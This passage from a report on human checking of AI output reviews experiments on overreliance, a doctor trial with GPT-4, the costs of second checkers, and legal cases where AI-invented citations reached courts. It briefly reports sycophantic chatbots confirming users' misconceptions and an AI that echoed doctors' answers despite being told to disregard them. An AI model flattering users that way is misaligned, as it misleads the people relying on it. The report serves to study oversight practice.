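| Made the same mistake as the model, so saw no answer | n/a | 1.92% |
| Rejected a right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance but also make people disregard more correct advice. The first two experiments fit the second half of that conclusion. The third fits only if one counts just the advice people saw. That comparison is misleading because people saw advice only after disagreeing with it. Across all decisions, as in the tree, they more often agreed with the model when it was wrong (2.82% against 2.12%) and less often contradicted it when it was right.

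The row for shared mistakes explains the reversal. About a quarter of the model's errors matched the participant's own first answer, so no warning appeared. When a warning did appear, participants kept their own correct answer 84% of the time if the model was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time if the model was right. The model made only three mistakes in every 40 pairs, so the figures for its errors rest on few cases.

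### Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US doctors work through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. They randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders, so that 27 doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 43 answered first and then revised. In both orders, the AI also compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis.

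Doctors using only conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, scored 75%. Those who used the AI as a second opinion scored 82%, and those who used it as a first opinion scored 85%. The AI alone scored higher than both groups, with 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section.

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect the patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Judging first showed no accuracy benefit in this trial and may have done some harm.

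One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not independent, and an AI that repeats the doctor's view can't correct it. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to disregard those answers, but they still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor answered first, and in 3% of those where the AI answered first. People can get a more independent opinion from a chatbot by asking in a fresh conversation, without mentioning their own.

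Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. The written cases gave the AI an advantage, because they contained the history and test results that a doctor would normally have to gather.

### When the AI is much better than the people

The tree's answer differs from the AI's only if both people disagree with the AI. This improves the decision when both people are right and the AI is wrong, which has a chance of *p*²(1 − *q*), and spoils it when both are wrong and the AI is right, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)²*q*. The tree is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if

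*q* < *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

| Accuracy of each person | The tree beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the two people are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the people correct 98 AI mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and introduce 72 new ones. If the AI's accuracy improves to 95%, they correct about 25 mistakes and introduce about 86, so the organisation would make fewer mistakes by accepting every AI answer.

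The real limits are probably lower, because people and AI share some of their mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasts. The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, even for rearrest predictions, where the AI was only slightly better than a single person. But the tree beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It therefore suits organisations that already pay for several independent opinions, as in breast-cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. It is less suitable for an office that bought a chatbot to save staff from reading all the bids.

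People may still help in some cases even if they don't help on average. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, while GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. After a first experiment with 1,501 people, the researchers worked out which arrangements of people and AI should be most accurate and tested five of them in a second experiment.

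| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its estimate | 74.9% |
| Best statistical combination of the AI's and people's estimates | 75.3% |

In the first experiment, people did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI was no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the AI. Leaving the confident cases to the AI also cut people's average time per statement by more than half, counting the automated statements as taking no time.

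On the uncertain cases, it made almost no difference whether people saw the AI's estimate: the result was 0.2 points lower when they judged without it, which could be chance. An independent judgement was therefore useful on those statements, but no more useful than one made with the AI's estimate in view. The last row of the table also suggests that a better way of combining the human and AI estimates would have gained little. That isn't quite a test of judging first, because the people whose estimates were used had already seen the AI's.

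People used the AI poorly on the confident cases mostly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's information about the right weight but overrated their own. That overconfidence may also be why so few people in the ten datasets gave up their first answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found the same kind of imbalance. Its participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those trials.

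An office can't easily copy the arrangement that worked best. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's raw scores against a large set of statements with known answers, so that about 90% of statements given an estimate of 0.9 were true. When a chatbot writes "I'm confident" in a memo, the reader has no such guarantee. GPT-4o is also an old model, and untrained people can probably improve on a current one over a narrower range.

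People are most likely to add something useful when they have information the AI lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. Including extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, made a statistical model better at predicting these judges' decisions but worse at predicting those of the less successful judges. The better judges may have picked out the details that mattered, though the sample is small. Similarly, an analyst who knows that Supplier B missed its last two deadlines has a reason to overrule a memo based only on the bids.

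### Is disagreement a reason for a second opinion?

Medical ethicists have debated a rule very similar to the tree. In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement": if an AI contradicts the diagnosis of the doctor in charge, another doctor must give a second opinion. They argued that two doctors, unlike a doctor and an AI, can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the decision.

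Under the rule, Kempt and Nagel's second doctor discusses the case with the first, whereas the tiebreaker in the tree works without knowing what anyone else thinks. Discussion means that somebody can explain the decision to the patient, but the first doctor may sway the second. An organisation could get some of the benefits of both discussion and independence by having the second doctor write down a diagnosis before the conversation starts.

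In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) compare the rule with two alternatives. One is for doctors to defer to the AI because it is more accurate or has learned from many experts. The other is for doctors to overrule it. Many laws and guidelines say doctors must be able to do this, but usually don't specify when they should. Pozzi and colleagues accept that each can be right in some situations but object to applying any of them automatically.

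In one hypothetical case, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Waiting for a second doctor could delay urgent treatment. The second doctor might also recommend a third option, such as a drug that dissolves the clot, leaving three opinions and no majority. The tree avoids that problem only because its questions have two possible answers, so a choice among five suppliers could also end without a majority.

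Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that every disagreement must be settled in favor of one side. The AI's recommendation might prompt the doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. A procedure that only counts votes would never produce that compromise. But compromise also depends on the first doctor's willingness to reconsider, and in the ten datasets, people who disagreed with a correct AI changed their answer only about a third of the time.

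Their most practical objection is that all three approaches assume no further check is needed when the person and the AI agree. But both can be wrong. In the worked example, the first person and the AI make the same mistake in 60 of every 1,000 cases, and in the face-matching experiment this happened in about 19 of every 1,000. If the analyst forgets about delivery charges when she reads the bids, and the chatbot leaves them out of its memo, both will choose Supplier B and nobody will ask for a second opinion. To catch such cases, the office would have to send its second person some of the decisions on which the analyst and the chatbot agree.

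## Why separate the person who prompts from the person who checks?

An office could give every memo to a checker who had no part in producing it, rather than sending a second person some of the agreed decisions as a spot check. The usual argument for this is that prompters make poor checkers, because they may overvalue a memo they helped to make, their conversation with the chatbot has already shaped their view of it, and they want the task finished. These reasons are plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether outsiders find more errors than prompters in the same AI output. The argument therefore depends on indirect evidence and on the record of older professions that split the two jobs.

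### Liking what you helped to make

People tend to value things more if they helped make them. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble themselves. Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, tested for it with AI-generated images. In their online experiment with 174 people in Germany, participants valued images more highly when more human effort had gone into creating them.

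For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held a competition in which participants made an image with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and the creators of the ten best-rated images each won $25. On a scale from 0 to 10, creators scored their own images 1.7 points higher than rival entrants did, and 2.0 points higher than people who only judged. They did so even though entrants took only about six minutes on average and half of them generated no more than two images.

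The gap may overstate how far creators misjudged their work. A high score for one's own image could help win the money, so some creators may have given scores they didn't believe. People also submitted whichever of their images they liked best, and a stranger with different taste would like it less. But entrants' scores for rivals' images weren't significantly lower than those from people with nothing to win, so there was no clear sign of sabotage.

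Neither experiment asked anyone to find a mistake. An analyst could be fond of her memo and still notice a wrong total.

The person who prompts an AI may not feel very attached to its output. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, had 31 people write short stories of 150 to 200 words, with and without GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rate how much each story felt like theirs.

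| How the person produced the story | Sense of ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Three-word prompt | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Wrote it without AI | 6.29 |

Ownership did not rise further with prompts longer than this. A follow-up by Joshi and Vogel (2026), *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tedious to submit, for example by requiring people to hold down the button for up to a minute. People wrote more and felt more ownership. AI suggestions for expanding the prompt made prompts longer still but did not increase ownership, perhaps because the extra words didn't come from the writer's own thinking. Timing also seems to matter. In *Timing Matters* (2025), ownership of ideas averaged 3.97 among people who used an LLM from the start and 4.99 among those who first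 thought alone.

So overvaluing is more of a worry when the analyst spent an hour steering the memo than when she got it with a single-line prompt. It may also be more of a worry if she formed an independent judgement first, even though that step is otherwise useful.

A weak sense of ownership doesn't guarantee a fair assessment, though. In Lima and colleagues' study, creators scored their own images higher than other people did, yet rival entrants were more willing to call them the authors than they were themselves. One of the four questions in Joshi and Vogel's measure of ownership is about responsibility, so an analyst who feels that the memo isn't really hers may have no urge to defend it, but she may also not feel answerable for its mistakes.

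### The conversation, and the wish to be finished

The person who prompts has usually told the chatbot what she thinks. If the analyst begins with "B looks cheapest, can you write that up?", the memo may favour Supplier B because she did, and then seem to confirm her view. The doctors in Everett's trial had this problem when they pasted their own diagnoses into the chat.

Some chatbots reinforce a user's mistakes by agreeing too readily. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 novices debugged machine-learning code with two chatbots, one much more agreeable than the other. People brought misconceptions to both at similar rates and relied on both about equally, but they spent significantly more of their time overrelying on the agreeable one because it kept confirming their misconceptions. A colleague who receives only the memo and the bids isn't exposed to the conversation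 with the chatbot, although the memo can still sway them.

The wish to be finished can be added to the inequality from the first section, in which a reviewer checks when *p* × *L* > *c*. A prompter who finds an error usually has to fix it. If fixing it costs her *r*, checking pays only when

*p* × (*L* − *r*) > *c*

The reviewer in that section thought 1 memo in 20 was wrong and stood to lose an hour from a missed error, so a check was worth three minutes to her. If she also had to spend 40 minutes correcting any error she found, the check would be worth only one minute. A checker who can hand the memo back doesn't spend that correction time, *r*. But if the analyst's name is on the memo, the checker may also have little to lose from a missed error, which makes *L* smaller. Separation could therefore make checking more or less attractive, depending on who answers for the result.

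*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a newsroom study, found that people who prompted an AI tool let its errors through. These creators used the tool to help make short news videos. It had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors in the videos and 15 of the 19 minor ones, according to an editor who discussed them with the creators. The creators had accepted and filmed these errors, even though the work was in their own field. The paper suggests that people on a deadline may skim AI content without checking it carefully. The study didn't compare creators with outsiders, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have caught more.

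A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run. Experimenters could plant the same errors in two copies of a memo, then give one copy to the person who prompted it and the other to someone new, with the same sources and time limit. They would count the errors each person caught and the sound claims each wrongly rejected. A third group, also new to the memo, could receive it with the full conversation attached. If that group did as badly as the prompters, seeing the conversation would be the likely problem. If it did as well as the other newcomers, taking part in the conversation would be the more likely problem.

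### What accountants and banks separate

Accountants call the principle *separation of duties*. The person who approves a payment shouldn't also make it, record it and reconcile the books with the bank statement. A clerk who did all four could invent a supplier, pay it and hide the payment. When different people do these jobs, a thief usually needs an accomplice.

The arrangement is aimed mainly at dishonesty, but it also catches honest mistakes, because the person who reconciles the books compares two records from different places. A colleague who rereads the analyst's memo has no second record to compare it with unless they also open the bids.

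Banks separate the building and checking of their statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, the staff who validated a model generally had no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the validation, as long as someone independent critically reviewed their work.

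US regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* puts less weight on who does the checking, and says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. It still calls for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. It also warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. The guidance draws on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and contains no figures on how many faults independent validators catch.

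The guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative AI. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and uses the government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and banks may adapt the independence of their checks to the use. So neither document requires a bank to have a second person check a memo that an analyst prompted a chatbot to write.

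Validating a model is also a different job from checking a memo. Validators can run a model on thousands of past loans and see how often it was wrong, but the colleague has only one memo about a contract that hasn't started.

### How much a second checker can catch

Suppose a year's memos contain 100 errors and the analyst misses 30% of them when she checks. A colleague then checks what she has passed. The share of errors that gets past both is

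*m* × *s*

where *m* is the share the analyst misses and *s* is the share of those that the colleague misses too. If the colleague also misses 30%, and is no more likely to miss an error because the analyst did, 9 of the 100 get through. If the colleague passes 80% of what the analyst passed, 24 do.

| | Errors that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Analyst checks alone | 30 |
| Colleague misses 30% of what she missed | 9 |
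| Colleague misses 80% of what she missed | 24 |
| Same, but she relaxes and misses 40% herself | 32 |
| She stops checking, and the colleague misses 30% of all errors | 30 |

One reason *s* might be high is that the errors the analyst misses are likely to be hard to spot. The colleague may also take her approval as a sign that the memo is sound, or have too little time to do more than skim it.

The last two rows show what happens if the analyst takes less care because somebody else will check. With *s* at 80%, adding the second checker makes the result worse once the analyst's own miss rate rises above 37.5%.

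Whether the second check is worth the time also depends on *s*. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 memos, 50 of which contain an error, and misses 15 of the errors. A colleague then rechecks every memo, taking 20 minutes on each. If the colleague's misses are independent of the analyst's, the second check catches 10 or 11 of the 15 remaining errors, which takes about 32 hours of checking per error caught. If the colleague misses 80% of them, it catches three, at about 111 hours each.

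A 30% miss rate may be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Two such experts working independently would miss 31% of errors between them, compared with 56% for one. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the second expert would catch about 12 more errors but also wrongly object to about 85 more correct outputs.

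Extra checkers help more when they miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93, because they found partly different errors. (Litvak didn't count false alarms, which pooling would also have increased.) The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Supplier B's missing delivery charge is also an omission, so more readers of the memo might not notice it.

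### When two nurses check the same drug

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. The check can be independent, with each nurse verifying the drug, dose and patient separately. It can also be "primed", with one nurse telling the other what to expect, as in "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a record of a completed double check doesn't show which kind took place.

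The best-known comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is a fall of 29%, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 medications, and the researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically. If the first nurse was equally careful either way, the second nurse would have missed 71% of the errors the first had missed, which is much closer to the 80% in the table above than to the 30%.

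A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the comparisons it covered didn't establish whether nurses had checked independently. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show that single checks are as safe, and staff can only report the errors they notice.

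*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked all drugs. Units with no double check did not have significantly higher odds than units that checked all drugs. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily they report errors.

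These results may be weak because staff often don't carry out the check as designed. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the most common step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists reasons for skipping double checks on real wards, including interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available and thinking that the check is unnecessary. An office with a two-signature rule could easily have the same problems.

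### Two people and one automated aid

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. They compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss a problem the aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

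Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with professional aircrews in 2001, and automation bias persisted. This time neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect. After a false engine-fire warning in one scenario, crew members remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared, as pilots flying alone had done in earlier research.

Groups may even rely on AI more than individuals do. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked individuals and groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI. Groups followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but were more confident when they did overturn a wrong recommendation.

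These experiments added a second person without separating the two jobs. Both pilots watched the same instruments and could talk throughout, and the groups discussed the same advice. The results are a reason for caution when an analyst and a colleague go through the memo together at her desk. They are weaker evidence about a colleague who works through the bids alone, like the tiebreaker in the hybrid confirmation tree.

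### What separation costs

A separate checker doesn't know everything the prompter knows. The analyst may have left out Supplier D, the lowest bidder, because it had lost its safety certificate. A colleague who doesn't know this might reject a sound memo for the omission. Giving the colleague the full conversation would explain it, but would also pass on the analyst's assumptions and the chatbot's agreement with them. As a compromise, the colleague could check the memo against the bids and write down any objections before reading the conversation.

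Each person may also leave the work to the other. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the objections to double checks, along with the extra workload. The analyst might send the memo on without reading it closely because a colleague will check it, and the colleague might approve it because the analyst knows the bids better. An office can make this less likely by giving them different tasks, so that it is clear who should catch each kind of error. For example, the analyst might confirm that the chatbot had every bid in full, while the colleague recalculates each supplier's total from the bids.

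### What the checker needs

The checker has to know which parts of the memo AI wrote. A colleague who believes that the analyst read every bid will reasonably concentrate on her reasoning and trust her figures. If a chatbot extracted the figures, they need checking too, as does every source it cites. The OCC, for example, discloses in a note in its framework that it prepared the document with AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. It is unclear from the note whether that human also wrote the prompts. Open-source maintainers have found that people don't always volunteer that they used AI, so an office should probably ask on a form.

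The colleague who checks the memo also needs the bids. With only the memo, they can notice that two figures contradict each other, but not that both are wrong or that a charge is missing. Links to the exact pages make checking quicker, but they lead only to what the chatbot used. To find an omission, the colleague has to take each cost in the bids, or each cost on a list of what every bid should include, and look for it in the memo.

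All this takes time that a manager has to schedule. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and the colleague receives 30 memos a day, the checks alone would take ten hours. The colleague will skim the memos and sign them after barely checking them. The office would do better to have the colleague properly check only the five memos with the most money at stake.

Finally, the checker must be able to reject the work. The banks' idea of effective challenge includes standing and influence because an expert whom managers can ignore won't change much. A junior employee who checks a director's memo may see the mistake and say nothing. The checker should be able to stop the memo without the prompter's permission, and somebody other than the prompter should judge the checker's performance. Rejecting a memo also shouldn't create much work for the checker. A checker who has to rewrite rejected memos has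 the same reason to overlook errors that the analyst had.

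## What happened where a second person was supposed to check?

In three well-documented legal cases from 2025 and 2026, AI errors reached a court mainly because people skipped a check. Lawyers assumed that a colleague had verified the citations, ignored a rule to verify them, or let a draft go out before anyone had reviewed it. Only one case involved a check that apparently took place but missed the errors. At software companies, by contrast, reviewers still approve a great many changes but have less and less time to read each one.

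### An outline passes between two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jacquelyn Lacey accused her insurer of wrongly denying or delaying coverage. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. Michael Wilner, a retired judge, was the special master, which meant that he settled disputes over evidence on the court's behalf. In April 2025 he asked both sides for briefs on whether State Farm could keep certain documents confidential. Lacey's brief went through these hands:

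1. On 9 April, Trent Copeland of Ellis George emailed K&L Gates an outline. He had found some of its cases with AI tools, including CoCounsel and Google's Gemini, and didn't mention this. He was busy preparing for a trial.
2. Keian Vahedy of K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not the ones from the outline.
3. Ryan Keech, also of K&L Gates, read the draft on 12 April and made general comments. He didn't check the citations.
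4. On 13 April, Copeland approved the revised brief and said that Ellis George would finalise and file it. The firm filed it the next day, again without checking the citations.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

Each lawyer believed that somebody else had checked the citations or would check them. Vahedy used to work at Ellis George, trusted its standards and believed that the outline was "already cite checked". Keech presumed that Ellis George would check the citations before filing. Copeland assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check them. Nobody checked the outline's cases, so the previous section's calculation, in which a second checker catches some of what the first one misses, doesn't apply here.

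When Ellis George filed the brief, the lawyers at K&L Gates didn't know that Copeland had used AI, and they hadn't asked. Their firm blocked AI research tools for lawyers without special training. Neither Keech nor Vahedy had access, so they may have had little reason to think about invented cases.

K&L Gates learned more that afternoon, when Wilner emailed the lawyers to ask about two citations in the brief. He couldn't find one of the cases, or a long quotation attributed to another. Keech later wrote that the citation check, whatever it had consisted of, had clearly gone wrong, but he thought the trouble was probably limited to those two citations and caused by problems with formatting and uploading the brief. Copeland supplied replacements for the two, Vahedy confirmed that they were accurate, and that evening Ellis George filed a new version, which still contained about half a dozen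 AI errors.

The lawyers had treated Wilner's email as just a list of two corrections. Two bad citations from the same source should have sharply raised the perceived chance of an error in the rest of the outline, which is *p* in the first section's inequality. Checking the rest would also have been quick. Wilner ordered a check on 15 April, and three days later Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each submitted a list of the same ten corrections, some of them only wrong page numbers or stray quotation marks. They had compared notes, so the lists weren't independent, but the errors were clearly easy to find.

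Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He disregarded their briefs, refused the request for documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it for his own fees. He declined to punish any lawyer individually. He faulted Copeland for passing on AI research without saying so and K&L Gates for not checking it, but he thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. Wilner wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he almost cited them in an order.

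### Training, a policy and a citation check

Lacey's lawyers had never agreed who would check what. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, had written rules. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the case of Prince Global Holdings under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvencies. The motion cited cases that didn't exist and misquoted others. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who took responsibility, described the firm's safeguards in a letter to the judge:

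- Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*.
- The office manual required lawyers to verify all AI output independently before it left the firm.
- The firm also had an ordinary process for checking citations, which didn't depend on anyone saying that they had used AI.

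Dietderich told the judge that lawyers hadn't followed the AI rules on this motion and that the ordinary citation check had also missed the errors (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Sullivan & Cromwell had to correct dozens of items across several documents.

Neither outlet explains why the ordinary check failed. The checker may have run out of time on an emergency motion, or may have looked mainly at the form of each citation, such as the abbreviation and page number, which an AI can get right for a case that doesn't exist. These two problems would need different remedies. More training seems unlikely to help with either, since the lawyers had already been told about this exact risk, and a record of completed training doesn't show that someone looked up a case.

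Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side of the dispute, found the errors. Earlier in 2026, its lawyers were working with another firm, Just Food Law, on a proposed class action against Amazon. A Just Food Law attorney used AI on a filing, and according to Law360 the Boies Schiller lawyers failed to catch the invented content. Different lawyers may have been involved, and two cases prove very little, but the contrast makes sense. A lawyer has more incentive to find a false citation in an opponent's motion, where it gives them an advantage, than in a partner firm's draft, where it means an awkward conversation and more work before the deadline.

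Sullivan & Cromwell later reviewed all its filings in the Prince case again. It found some clerical mistakes but no other errors that it thought came from AI. It was also considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

### A judge's draft that skipped its review

Judges have staff who draft for them, so the same hand-off problem arises in their chambers. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action while a case proceeds. One of his law clerks had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it from public court records. The defendants asked for corrections, and three days later Wingate replaced the order.

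Every draft in Judge Wingate's chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation check. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' Administrative Office that someone had mistakenly posted an early draft that had not been through this review, and he attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". The clerk's use of AI produced the false statements, but the draft became a court order because nothing physically prevented an unreviewed document from going out.

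Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, also withdrew an order that his staff had drafted with AI. The two judges' orders misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals then banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and introduced a multi-level review. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff must also print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft.

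Wingate's new review could fail the same way the old one did, if somebody again posts a draft too early. The printed cases may be the more useful change. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and anyone about to post the order would notice if the printouts were missing. But a printout shows only that a case exists, so someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. To catch a mention of someone who was never involved in the lawsuit, the second clerk would need the court record rather than the printed cases.

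Neals's ban has a different weakness, because it covers only what his own staff write. K&L Gates restricted AI tools but still put AI-generated citations into its brief, because they came in an outline from another firm. Wilbur reports a similar Canadian case, *Reddy v. Saroya*, in which a contractor drafted a court document containing invented citations and Alberta's Court of Appeal held the lawyer who used it ultimately responsible. The lawyer had apparently banned AI tools at the firm. A judge's chambers can't keep AI text out either, because lawyers send it in with their briefs, as Lacey's lawyers did to Wilner.

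The courts' guidance is fairly loose. The Administrative Office issued interim suggestions on 31 July 2025 that allow staff to use AI and recommend that they consider whether to disclose it. In *Lacey*, disclosure might have prompted K&L Gates to check the outline. But an office that verifies citations only when someone discloses using AI will miss cases of undisclosed use.

| Document | What happened to the check | Who found the errors |
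|---|---|---|
| Lacey's brief | Each firm left the outline's citations to the other | The special master, who looked up the cases |
| Prince Global motion | Lawyers didn't follow the AI rules, and an ordinary citation check missed the errors | Opposing lawyers |
| Wingate's order | Somebody posted the draft before review | The parties the order was directed against |

### Nobody reports the errors that colleagues catch

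These cases are good evidence of how a second check can fail, but not of how often. If an associate spots an invented court case the night before a deadline, she deletes it, and nobody outside the firm hears about it. If she misses it and the other side notices, it may be in the newspapers within a week. The public cases are therefore almost all failures, and we have no count of the documents that somebody checked successfully.

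They also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show in a few minutes that a case doesn't exist. It is much harder to show that an AI summarised a real case too favourably, and people may rarely notice such errors. The remedies have the same bias. Wingate's printouts work well against invented cases, which are what got him into trouble, but much less well against misleading summaries.

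Courts are also unusual in having an opponent who reads everything and wants to find mistakes. In the supplier example, the losing bidders would have good reason to look for Supplier B's missing delivery charge, but they never see the analyst's memo. If the office's own check fails, the office may not discover the mistake until the invoice arrives.

### What Amazon did or didn't require

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the report, which drew on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and on a briefing for a staff meeting. Amazon disputed the approval requirement when Fortune asked about it, according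 to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Proceed with caution'*.

| | *Financial Times* report | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | The briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | Only one of the incidents was related to AI, and none involved AI-written code |
| Must a senior engineer approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes them | No |

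Outsiders can't settle this without the documents, but the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Treadwell's email reportedly described measures that the meeting would help to introduce, and managers could have dropped or narrowed the approval rule afterwards. That is only a guess, and Amazon's denial to Fortune was plain.

Amazon later said that in the single incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). Amazon calls this a user error with a cause unrelated to AI, and says its systems let the error have a wider effect than it should have. But if an AI tool inferred the advice from the wiki, as the wording seems to mean, then the engineer acted on wrong AI output, which is overreliance. A reviewer looking only for AI-written code wouldn't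 have caught the error, because the engineer made the change. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to ask where the engineer got the idea.

Canadian Occupational Safety also describes a 90-day "code safety reset", based on internal documents reported by several outlets. It covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers changing these systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The documents call this "controlled friction". The same reports attribute about 120,000 lost orders to an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million to another on 5 March.

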